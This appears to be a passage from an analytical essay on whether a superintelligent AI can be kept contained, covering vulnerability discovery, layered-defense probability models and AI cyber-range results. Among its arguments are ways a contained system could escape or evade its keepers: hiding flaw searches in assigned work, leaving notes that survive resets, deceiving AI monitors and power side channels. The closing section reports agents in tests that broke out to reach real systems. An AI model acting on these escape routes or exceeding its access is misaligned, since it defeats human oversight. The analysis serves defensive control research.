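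Chance still affects which vulnerabilities are found, even when the same model repeats a search. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each of several models twice on the same software. Depending on the model, an average run found between 68 and 91 percent of what the two runs found together. In *HoF-Bench*, one attempt found 68 percent of what four attempts did, and four attempts by four different models did slightly better than four by the best model. These figures come from small sets of test programs, so they can't be compared directly with how often human researchers rediscovered each other's finds in 2017.

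Overlap between the flaws that attacker and defender find protects a container less than it protects ordinary software. Suppose both run the same tool and it finds the same five of ten flaws for each. The attacker then has no zero-days, whereas unrelated searches would have left 2.5 on average. But five flaws remain, and a better searcher can find them. If the attacker finds all ten, the overlap makes no difference.

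In principle, overlap between searches can also help estimate the total number of flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next catch. If two independent searches each find 50 flaws and have 25 in common, each has found about half of the flaws, so the total is about 100. But searchers with similar tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low, and the estimate leaves out flaws that neither searcher can recognize.

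### Whether the flaws run out

The web browser Firefox is a hard test of this because Mozilla had already spent years searching it for vulnerabilities with expert review and fuzzing. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see what breaks. In early 2026, a scan with Claude Opus 4.6 still led to 22 security fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* then announced that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview.

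Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025. A sample of the AI-discovered bugs included one that was 15 years old and one that was 20. Firefox runs each website inside a restricted process, or sandbox, so an attacker with a high-severity bug usually has to combine it with others to get out and take over the browser.

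So one of the world's more carefully checked programs had hundreds of serious flaws that nobody had noticed, which strongly supports premise 2 as a description of ordinary software. Mozilla was nevertheless optimistic, writing that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Its engineers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about it, and they had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. But they warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand.

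Any unchanging program has a finite number of defects, but that doesn't determine how hard the last one is to find. The observation about human researchers is also weaker than it sounds. Mythos could report only the flaws it recognized, and Mozilla could confirm only the ones its engineers understood, so bugs that neither could understand would not have appeared in the results. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, assuming that they can repair the flaws and get the repairs to users quickly.

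Mozilla also reported a success of the kind that Anderson had in mind when he suggested removing many bugs with one repair. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the templates that some of its privileged code relies on. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes by default. When its staff read the logs of the AI searches, they found many attempts to escape by this route, all of which the change had defeated. (Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, has a similar appeal, since it can rule out a whole class of flaws without anyone having to find each one.)

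People were still finding flaws in Firefox in the autumn. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on October 13, lists several high-impact sandbox escapes. Two weeks later, Firefox 159 fixed another 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Mozilla's staff found 102 of the 167, OpenAI 41, and independent researchers 24.

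Mozilla had changed both its release schedule and its way of publishing flaws, so the drop from 271 to 167 does not necessarily show progress. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that published counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. The totals also do not show whether Mozilla was still working through old flaws or programmers were adding new ones.

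In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, proposes using the age of reported vulnerabilities to test whether most have already been found. If tools have found nearly all the old vulnerabilities, new reports should concern recently written code, and the average age of the reported flaws should fall toward zero. In April 2026, curl's figures showed no such fall, and the rate of bug fixes was not falling either. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but noted that one project is weak evidence.

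Curl's history that year also shows how easily a defender can assume that few flaws are left when a tool has only reached its limits. In the March 13, 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that he thought the AI analyzers had found most of the problems they could find in the existing code. On his blog, he announced that the release planned for October 14 would fix 22 vulnerabilities, compared with nine in the previous release. One was the first that the project had rated as high severity since 2023. By the newsletter's October 24 issue, another 13 vulnerabilities had been confirmed, and about ten new reports were arriving every day. Some of this may have been a backlog, because the team had refused all vulnerability reports during July.

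The most encouraging result came in November, when Anthropic scanned curl and reported 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that his team confirmed only five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report was so wrong that its proposed repair would have created the vulnerability it described. Perhaps serious flaws are becoming scarce in curl, which is far smaller than a browser. But the project had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg did not know which model Anthropic had used. A stronger model might find more, as happened after March.

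### Cheaper searching

The AI entrepreneur Richard Socher argues in *AI Safety Paradox* that superintelligence will help defenders because it makes searching for vulnerabilities cheap. If a defender has a budget *B* and it costs *c* to find and close each way of attacking a system, the defender can close *B*/*c* of them. With $1 million, the defender can close 1,000 at $1,000 each, or 100,000 if the cost falls to $10. If the number of possible attacks is finite, a low enough cost lets the defender close them all, and making attacks cheaper then no longer helps the attacker.

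This is also a saturation argument, but it relies on lower costs, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe's relies on more effort. It holds if *c* falls far enough for every flaw, including the hardest. But *c* includes the cost of repair as well as discovery, and repair costs have not fallen as fast. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Two weeks after Anthropic's scan, curl's maintainers had not dealt with 11 of the bugs it reported. The cost also varies from flaw to flaw, so a defender may spend very little fixing all the cheap ones and still be exposed to attacks on the others.

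Socher says the argument fails if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders cannot. He thinks this is unlikely where both sides have access to similar intelligence. In containment, however, the system best able to find vulnerabilities is the one being contained. Its keepers benefit from cheap superhuman searching only if they can use that system, or another like it, to check the container and can trust the results.

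### A changing container and a frozen one

Firefox and curl keep getting new flaws because their developers keep changing the code. A container has to do much less than a browser, and its operators could decide to stop changing it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much difference this could make.

Let *S* be the number of flaws in a container, *i* the number that changes introduce each year, and *r* the yearly rate at which keepers find and remove each existing flaw. *S* changes at the rate *i* − *rS* and levels off at *i*/*r*, where keepers remove flaws as fast as changes add them. If *i* is zero, *S*₀e^(−*rt*) flaws remain after *t* years, where *S*₀ is the number at the start. Suppose that both containers start with 100 flaws and that *r* is 0.5 a year.

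| Years | Changing container, 20 new flaws a year | Frozen container, no new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 45 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.005 |

The number of flaws in the changing container settles at 40, or at 20 if its keepers work twice as fast. To keep the average below one, they would have to find and remove a typical flaw within about 18 days. At the original pace, the keepers of the frozen container have about an even chance of removing every flaw within ten years. If the yearly chance of escape is proportional to the number of flaws, that chance falls by 39 percent a year in the frozen container, so escape is not certain even over an unlimited future.

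No real container can be completely frozen, since repairs are changes too, and Stenberg notes that every bug fix may introduce a new problem. If one repair in ten adds a flaw, the number of flaws still falls, to about one after ten years. Long-term support versions of some software are already close to frozen, since they receive repairs but few or no new features. A commenter on Stenberg's post expects that most of their fixes will eventually be for mistakes made in earlier fixes. The keepers could make all of these repairs before they put a superintelligence inside the container.

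The illustration assumes that the keepers can recognize every flaw. If *U* flaws are beyond their understanding, the number left in the frozen container falls to *U* and stays there. Freezing also preserves these flaws, which a later rewrite might have removed by accident, and gives the system inside an unchanging target to study.

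## Layered defenses, where the attacker must succeed at every step

A container with flaws can still hold if no single flaw is enough to escape it, as with Firefox's sandbox. Engineers call this defense in depth, where several defenses are arranged so that an attacker must defeat all of them. Premise 1 of the argument is false for any container that achieves this.

Detection can also reverse the security rule. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009), a security instructor, argues that although an intruder often needs to exploit only one machine to compromise a whole organization, the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to begin responding. He calls this the intruder's dilemma. An intruder leaves many kinds of trace even on a single computer, and the more computers he takes over, the more likely somebody is to notice. This depends on how much the defenders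 can see, and Bejtlich concedes that a security team often can't see enough because it doesn't own the machines it protects.

Gaynor (2018) argues in *The worst truism in information security* that the original rule is untrue. It divides systems into secure and insecure, and since every large system has vulnerabilities, it makes them all insecure and every defense look pointless. Yet security teams do a lot of useful work without removing vulnerabilities. They confine programs so that an attacker needs a second flaw, scramble stored passwords so that a stolen file is less useful, and watch for intruders. When a system is monitored, the attacker has to be perfect, because one mistake may give him away. In Gaynor's view, defenders are winning as long as finding and using a vulnerability unnoticed costs more than the assets are worth.

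That test is hard to apply to a superintelligence. A thief gives up on a safe that costs more to crack than its contents are worth, but a system whose goals depend on getting out might value escape enormously and have little else to do with its effort. Gaynor also warns that defenders who misjudge their attacker can reach a rigorous but wrong conclusion that they are safe, for instance if they plan for amateurs and then face the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. People trying to contain a superintelligence could easily make a worse mistake if they have no experience with one.

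### Both rules are correct

The two rules apply to different arrangements. The earlier container, with 100 parts that must all hold, had a 63 percent chance of a breach. Suppose instead that there are 100 routes out, each with two barriers, and that each barrier has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that both barriers on a given route fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of the 100 routes opens is about 1 percent. With three barriers on every route, the chance of a breach falls to about 1 in 10,000.

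The same arithmetic works against the attacker when each step risks detection. An intruder who must take 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm, has a 37 percent chance of finishing unnoticed.

The arrangement of the container's defenses matters more than the choice of slogan. A single route with no second barrier can make the layers on all the other routes irrelevant. An alarm helps only if the detector works, somebody believes it, and the switch that cuts the power works, so here the defender must succeed at every step. If each of the three works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the keepers stop only about 73 percent of the intrusions that ought to set off the alarm.

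### Layers that have to stop the attacker

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models how layered defenses would perform against huge numbers of AI attackers. A computer worm already attacks on a huge scale, but every copy tries the same thing, so a defense that stops one copy will typically stop them all. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, asks what would happen if AI made each attack different. His models are more encouraging than his December 2025 op-ed, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, in which he warned that defense in depth could break down against large-scale attackers that adapt.

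In the first model, which he calls Blockade, each attack has to get through every layer in a single attempt. Let there be *n* layers, let each fail with probability *p*, and let there be *N* attacks. If the layers fail independently, one attack succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*^*n*, and all *N* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*. The likelihood *L* of at least one breach is what remains:

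*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

Lohn's example has ten weak layers, each of which fails 43 percent of the time. A single attack still has only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds is about 1 in 1,000. If the defender doubles the layers to 20, the chance for five attacks falls to about 1 in 4 million. The attacker would then need some 23,000 attacks to bring the chance back to about 1 in 1,000, or over 100 million attacks if there were 30 layers.

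Each extra layer multiplies the number of attacks the defender can withstand by 1/*p*, so attackers have to multiply their efforts each time the defender adds a layer. Giving every layer the same *p* is a cautious assumption, because uneven layers with the same average stop more attacks. For example, two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attacks, while a layer that always fails combined with one that never fails lets through none.

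### Layers that only have to slow the attacker

In the model that Lohn calls Delay, the attacker can break every layer, but each one takes him a time *τ*, during which the defenders have a constant chance per hour, *λ*, of noticing and removing him. He gets through all *n* layers unnoticed with probability e^(−*λτn*). The product *λτ* is the time he needs to break one layer divided by the average time the defenders need to notice him.

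At that ratio, a single attack gets through 20 layers about once in 485 million attempts. If AI makes both sides a million times faster, the ratio stays the same. The attacker can then make a million times as many attacks in a year, but 14 more layers offset that. The defender does much worse if only the attacker speeds up. If the attacker is ten times faster, *λτ* is 0.1, and a single attack gets through the 20 layers about 14 percent of the time.

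Lohn thinks it is hard to say which side AI will speed up more. Many attack steps are already as fast as the network allows, and attackers often go slowly to avoid triggering alerts. Defenders can also slow things down by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Keepers of a superintelligence could impose much longer delays than a business could, because they would lose little if every answer took a day.

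An earlier version of the model includes repairs. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) finds that the number of broken layers rises until the defenders repair them as fast as the attacker breaks them. It levels off at the time the defenders need to find and repair a layer, divided by the time the attacker needs to find and break one. If the defenders need ten days and the attacker needs one, about ten layers are broken at any time, and more than ten layers are enough to contain the attacker. Defenders can thus be slower than the attacker, but if it broke a layer every minute, the same defenders would need more than 14,400 layers. They would need even more if the attacker could hide the damage, because the model assumes that every broken layer gives them another chance to notice.

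### Attackers that keep their progress

A Blockade attacker has to start again after every failure. Lohn's third model gives the attacker a memory, so that a layer stays broken for him until the defenders discover him and repair everything. Let *p* now be the chance that one attempt breaks one layer. The attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before he breaks a layer, which makes *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failures for all the layers. If each attempt goes unnoticed with probability *u*, Lohn gives the chance that the whole campaign goes unnoticed as

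*u*^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

Layered defenses protect much less against an attacker who keeps his progress between attempts. With 15 layers and a 5 percent chance of breaking a layer at each attempt, an attacker who had to break all of them at once would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average, while one who keeps his progress would need 300. The defender then relies almost entirely on the chance of noticing him during those attempts.

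Lohn's main example has 15 defenses that each take an average of 20 attempts to break, a 5 percent chance of detection per attempt, and 100,000 separate attackers. Twenty attempts means 19 failures and a success, so the formula gives 15 × 19 = 285 chances to notice each attacker. The chance that a given attacker is never noticed is 0.95^285, or about 1 in 2.2 million. For 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 4.4 percent, which Lohn reports as less than 5 percent.

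This result makes the defender look much safer than the model's assumptions imply. The formula assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of attempts. But if each attempt is a matter of luck, some attackers will need far fewer, and they are the most likely to get through unnoticed. At each layer, the attacker has a 5 percent chance per attempt of breaking through, and each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing him. He therefore has about a 51 percent chance of breaking through a given layer before he is detected, and he gets through all 15 layers undetected about once in 22,000 campaigns. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five should succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 99 percent.

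The formula that allows for luck adds up the cases in which the attacker fails zero times, once, twice and so on before breaking a layer:

P(campaign goes unnoticed) = [*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*u*)]^*n*

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. With 22 layers instead of 15, the chance of a breach is again below 5 percent, and seven more layers would compensate for a hundredfold increase in the number of attackers. But the correction changes which improvements help most. In Lohn's version, doubling the number of layers has about the same effect as doubling the detection rate. Once luck is included, doubling the layers reduces the risk to about 0.02 percent, while doubling the detection rate reduces it only to about 1.2 percent.

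Lohn also leaves out some things that would matter in practice. A repair prompted by one attacker may stop others, and attackers might share what they learn. He expects them to be reluctant to share in case defenders are listening, but copies of a single AI system might be less reluctant.

### One attacker with far greater skill

Lohn models very large numbers of attackers. A contained superintelligence might get only one campaign, if its keepers shut it down for good at the first alarm. Then the 15 layers in his example look strong, with a failure rate of 1 in 22,000 even after the correction. But greater skill would raise the chance *p* of breaking a layer, reduce the chance of detection, or both. The table shows how this would affect a single campaign. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a superintelligence.

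| Chance of breaking a layer, per attempt | Chance of detection, per attempt | Success by Lohn's formula | Success allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 5% | 46% | 48% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 93% | 93% |

An attacker that is ten times as hard to notice has about a one in four chance of getting out. One that is no stealthier but breaks each layer in two attempts on average has nearly an even chance. The keepers get only about 15 opportunities to notice it, instead of 285. Lohn considers a similar attacker, which fails once against each defense and then knows how to beat it. A system that knew little about its container might need more attempts, which would help the keepers.

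Adding layers does little to counter this kind of improvement. To get back to 1 in 22,000 against the stealthier attacker, the keepers would need about 110 layers. Against one that is both stealthier and better at breaking layers, they would need about 2,000. Blockade has the same weakness. If the attacker can break each layer 90 percent of the time, Lohn's five attacks have an 88 percent chance of succeeding against ten layers, and it takes 81 layers to bring the risk back to 1 in 1,000. At 99 percent, it takes about 850. A few extra layers can offset a vast number of mediocre attackers, but far more are needed against one attacker that gets past each layer almost every time.

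AI models can get better at breaking in without getting much better at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evading detection. That is mildly good news for defenders who rely on alarms. But this is one comparison between two models, and success rates on test tasks can't be used in the formulas as the chance of escaping notice at each attempt.

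### One discovery that defeats every layer

All these calculations multiply the failure rates of separate layers, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure occurs when one event or discovery defeats several defenses at once. The cause might be a flaw in a processor that every layer runs on, or a keeper with the authority to switch everything off.

Let *c* be the probability of a common-cause failure that defeats every layer, and let *r* be the probability that the attacker gets through all of them in the ordinary way. Then

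total risk = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*

More layers make *r* smaller but do not change *c*, so the total can never fall below *c*. The table uses Lohn's 43 percent layers against a single attack, with an invented value of 1 percent for *c*.

| Layers | Risk if all layers are independent | Risk with a 1% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 44% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 20 | 0.000005% | 1.00% |

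The second ten layers add almost no protection. If an attacker has got through the first ten, there is about a 98 percent chance that the common cause let him through, in which case an eleventh layer would not have stopped him.

Lohn's 2019 paper allows for a milder form of dependence. Once one layer has failed, the chance that the next one fails is *p* multiplied by a factor *f*, which is greater than 1 if the layers tend to fail together. The chance of getting through all *n* layers is then *f*^(*n*−1)*p*^*n*. If *f* is 1.5, ten of the 43 percent layers all fail about 0.8 percent of the time, 38 times as often as if they were independent. As long as *fp* is less than 1, extra layers still help, and enough of them can bring the risk as close to zero as desired. This model is reasonable for layers that are somewhat alike, but it doesn't cover a single discovery that opens all of them.

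Dependence between attackers helps the defender, and Lohn finds that it has a larger effect than dependence between defenses. If a thousand copies of the same system think alike, a layer that stops one will probably stop the others. This does not help against a single system that is good enough to get out by itself.

Layers in real containers are unlikely to be fully independent. They often run on the same hardware, and the same few administrators set them up and hold the passwords. Yudkowsky's seven keys on one disk are an extreme case. Engineers can make layers less alike by using different suppliers, different kinds of chip and separate teams. A mechanical power switch has little in common with a text filter, so it is a better second layer than another filter would be. But every added device or program has its own flaws and may give the attacker a new route.

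The keepers' uncertainty about the system is another source of dependence, and using different suppliers doesn't remove it. If the first layer fails because the system is cleverer than expected, the second is likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose the keepers think there is a 90 percent chance that the system can defeat each layer only 10 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that it can defeat each layer 90 percent of the time. Each layer then has a 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, chance of failing. If the keepers treat ten such layers as independent, they will calculate a risk of 0.18^10, about 1 in 28 million. The correct figure is about 3.5 percent, nearly a million times higher, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they have underestimated the system.

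Ordinary defenders can check such guesses against past attacks, but keepers of a superintelligence can't. To claim a risk of one in a million, keepers would have to show that the combined chance of all common causes of failure is lower than that, and the number of layers is not evidence that it is.

### Long attacks on simulated networks

Some evidence on long attack chains comes from "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. A long chain was a real obstacle for some time. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested models with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps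 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. With larger budgets, the best single run reached step 22.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference between three and six.

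If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 percent chance of success at each one to complete the attack three times in ten, and a 98.4 percent chance to complete it six times in ten. Steps in a real attack differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry a failed one. Still, the calculation shows why a long chain can look safe for years and then quickly stop being an obstacle, since a gain of about two percentage points at each step doubles the overall success rate.

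The range had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have triggered an alert. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The results show that a model can complete many steps in a row, as an attacker must, but they don't test the intruder's dilemma, because nobody was there to detect the intruder. If each step had carried a 5 percent chance of an alarm that ended the attack, a model that would otherwise finish 60 percent of the time would finish about 12 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent per step, it would finish about 51 percent of the time.

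AISI has since tested models on a simulated network with much stronger defenses and no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work.

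The range also shows how a mistake can remove a layer without anyone noticing. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. But AISI had misconfigured a router, and its own checks missed the error. The models could therefore reach protected internal servers from the start without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no passwords. This makes the result stronger evidence about moving through a network from within, where a contained system starts, than about breaking into one from outside.

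Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no human or AI to respond to an incident. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he also expects such attacks to be detectable, but expects this to help only if defenders react in time.

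The running times roughly indicate how fast that would have to be. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Suppose a security team is equally likely to notice and stop the attack at any moment, as in Lohn's Delay model. The table gives the chance that the attack finishes first, for a team that needs a day on average and for one that needs four hours.

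| Length of the attack | Team needs 24 hours on average | Team needs 4 hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours | 17% | 0.002% |
| 15.4 hours | 53% | 2% |
| 5.3 hours | 80% | 27% |

A model that had to hide from the team might work more slowly than these did, giving the team more time but less to notice. However, the step from one Astra model to the next tripled the slower team's chance of being too late.

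## How a contained system differs from an ordinary attacker

The models that solved Zero Energy attacked somebody else's network, as a hired hacker would. Most of what we know about attackers and defenders comes from contests of this kind. A contained superintelligence would start locked inside a machine its defender owns, so a rule learned from human hackers may not apply to it.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviews the literature on cyber conflict and collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. He doesn't weigh them against each other, and most of the attackers he has in mind are states, criminals and activists. The last column of the table applies his arguments to a case he doesn't discuss, a single system in a container.

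| Argument | Favors | When the attacker is one system in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defender | Stronger |
| Defense can be resilient | Defender | Weaker, since backups don't undo an escape |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Defender | Stronger, if keepers understand what they see |
| Defenders can provision local resources | Defender | Stronger |
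| Attackers must penetrate all defenses | Defender | Holds if every route has several layers |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defender | Weaker, since few others guard a similar container |
| Attack takes time | Defender | Weaker if the system thinks fast |
| Offense risks escalation | Defender | Mostly gone, since nobody can retaliate against its country |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defender | Mostly gone, since the law doesn't deter it |
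| Attackers need only one success | Attacker | Holds, but one failure may be final |
| Attackers choose who to strike | Attacker | Gone until it escapes |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Attacker | Weaker, since it can act only while it is running |
| Attackers choose their goals | Attacker | Holds, since any unapproved effect is a breach |
| Targets are easy to find | Attacker | Holds, since it is already inside the target |
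| Defense requires reliability | Attacker | Weaker, since keepers can tolerate interruptions |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Attacker | Holds |
| The same weakness recurs in many components | Attacker | Holds if the container uses common parts |
| Many components depend on a few key ones | Attacker | Holds |

### What the keeper gains

A business runs whatever software its customers and staff need, often to a deadline, and then has to defend the result. Keepers can build a container for a single purpose, leave out everything else, and finish before they switch on the AI. Lohn reports the common wisdom that the best attackers will get into any target given enough time. But he points out that this depends on the target having many undiscovered flaws, and a small container that does one thing should have fewer.

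A contained system has no outside computer on which to prepare an attack in private. A human hacker can study a copy of the target's software on his own computers indefinitely without the target finding out, but every calculation the contained system makes runs on a processor that its keepers own and can inspect. Lohn describes a milder version of this problem for hackers who are already inside a victim's network. They can use the victim's computers or send data out to their own, but either may give them away, so they may have to make do with small programs. A superintelligence, however, probably needs a powerful computer to run at all, which its keepers have to supply, and it could hide a search for flaws among its assigned calculations.

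Keepers also control when the system runs, whereas a hacker can go on thinking while the defenders are asleep. If a system thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, an hour of running gives it about half a working year of thought. But the keepers can then pause it and spend a month reading the logs, and it makes no progress in the meantime.

Keepers can also restore a contained system to an earlier state, which nobody can do to a hacker. Suppose a container has 15 layers and the system has a 5 percent chance of breaking one at each attempt. Leaving detection aside, 300 attempts without a reset give it about a 54 percent chance of breaking all 15. If the keepers repair the container and restore the system after every 100 attempts, the chance over 300 attempts falls to about 1 in 2,500. The reset has to erase everything, including any notes the system has left for itself elsewhere in the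 container. Resets do little against a much better attacker. A system with a 50 percent chance at each attempt needs only about 30 attempts, so it would almost certainly escape before the first reset.

Ordinary attackers look strong partly because they can choose among many targets. If each of 1,000 companies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being breached when attacked, independently of the others, an attacker who tries them all has a 63 percent chance of breaching at least one. A contained system has only its own container to try, and if that is equally well defended, its chance is 1 in 1,000. News that hackers have broken into another company is therefore weak evidence about how secure any particular container is.

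A contained system can also lose more from a failed attack than an ordinary attacker does. Lohn notes that a hacker loses little when an attack fails, unless it reveals his techniques or equipment. A contained system's operators can erase it after its first attempt, and if they do, it has only that one chance to succeed. But they have to notice the attempt and be willing to give the system up. They will also be tempted to run many copies of a useful system, and then they have to contain every copy.

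### What the prisoner gains

In ordinary security, the closest thing to a contained superintelligence is an insider, such as a disgruntled employee. Lohn notes that insiders can do a lot of damage with little technical skill because they already have access. A superintelligence would have some of this access and far more skill, and it would start inside any defenses designed to keep outsiders out.

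The keepers can limit what the system learns by choosing what it reads, but this does less to protect the container. An attack on the container works through the inputs that the container's own software receives, and many of those come from the system. In the locked room, the system writes every answer that the display program has to handle. If some odd string of characters would make that program misbehave, the system is well placed to send it.

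A contained system that took no questions and gave no answers would be safer, but it would have no purpose. Lohn lists the need for reliable service as a handicap for defenders, who can't keep taking systems offline to repair them. Operators of a contained system can do so more easily, since they have no customers waiting. But every restriction reduces the benefit they built the system for, so they will be under pressure to relax the ones that never seem to stop anything. Every answer also goes to people, who can fail just as other parts of the containment can.

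Keepers can watch a contained system more closely than a company can watch an intruder, but they have to understand what they see. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of offensive hacking at the US National Security Agency, who said his team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. A superintelligence might likewise come to know its container better than the people who built it. It could also produce far more logs than people can read, so the keepers would need AI to read them. Lohn warns that attackers can deceive AI monitors, and that more capable models have historically given attackers more ways to deceive them.

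### More skill and new kinds of attack

A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding known kinds of flaws. It might also find kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

Keepers can partly prepare for greater skill. They know what sort of flaw to look for and can search for it with the best tools they have. They can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws with one change, as Mozilla did when it froze the prototypes in Firefox. If the change is complete, no attacker can exploit those flaws, however skilled.

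Preparing for an attack of an unknown kind is much harder. The keepers of the locked room can feed the display program stranger and stranger strings, and from each test they learn a little about how it would handle a still stranger one. But if it has never occurred to them that a computer could signal to the outside by varying how much power it draws, they will learn nothing about the electricity supply, however many strings they test. An unknown kind of attack can act like a common-cause failure, and the keepers have no good way to estimate how likely it is.

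This matters more to the argument than greater skill does. Greater skill supports premise 3, but keepers can respond by leaving fewer flaws to find. They can't search for a kind of attack they have never thought of, however, so premise 2 may remain true without their knowing it.

Lohn describes a level of AI ability at which an AI surpasses the best human experts but still faces hard limits, such as the bandwidth available for sending information out. He thinks such an AI is unlikely to break these limits and more likely to find unanticipated ways to invalidate the assumptions behind them or behind the systems that rely on them. This narrows the problem somewhat, because keepers can look for new attacks in their own assumptions, and a short list of assumptions is easier to guard than a whole system. But the keepers have to write that list, and they may leave out assumptions they don't know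 they are making.

An ordinary defender can find some of his blind spots by hiring testers about as skilled as his likely attackers. The keepers of a superintelligence have no such testers, unless they can trust the system itself or one like it. They can test with weaker models, but the results can be misleading. In AISI's results on Zero Energy, for example, tests with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have given no warning that GPT-6 Astra could get through.

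### AI agents that got out in 2026

AI agents have already reached real systems from test environments that were supposed to contain them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests that were meant to be cut off from the internet. That same month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents the company was testing got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

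Neither company describes a system trying to get free for its own sake. OpenAI's agents were mostly looking for answers to their test, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Containment failed in both cases, but neither failure was final in the way premise 4 requires. OpenAI stopped its test runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Anthropic's runs had ended by the time it found the break-ins, and none of its models had copied itself out. Agents at both companies had obtained private data, which nobody can undo, but people were still in charge of the agents.

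### Ordinary mistakes or the gap the rule predicts

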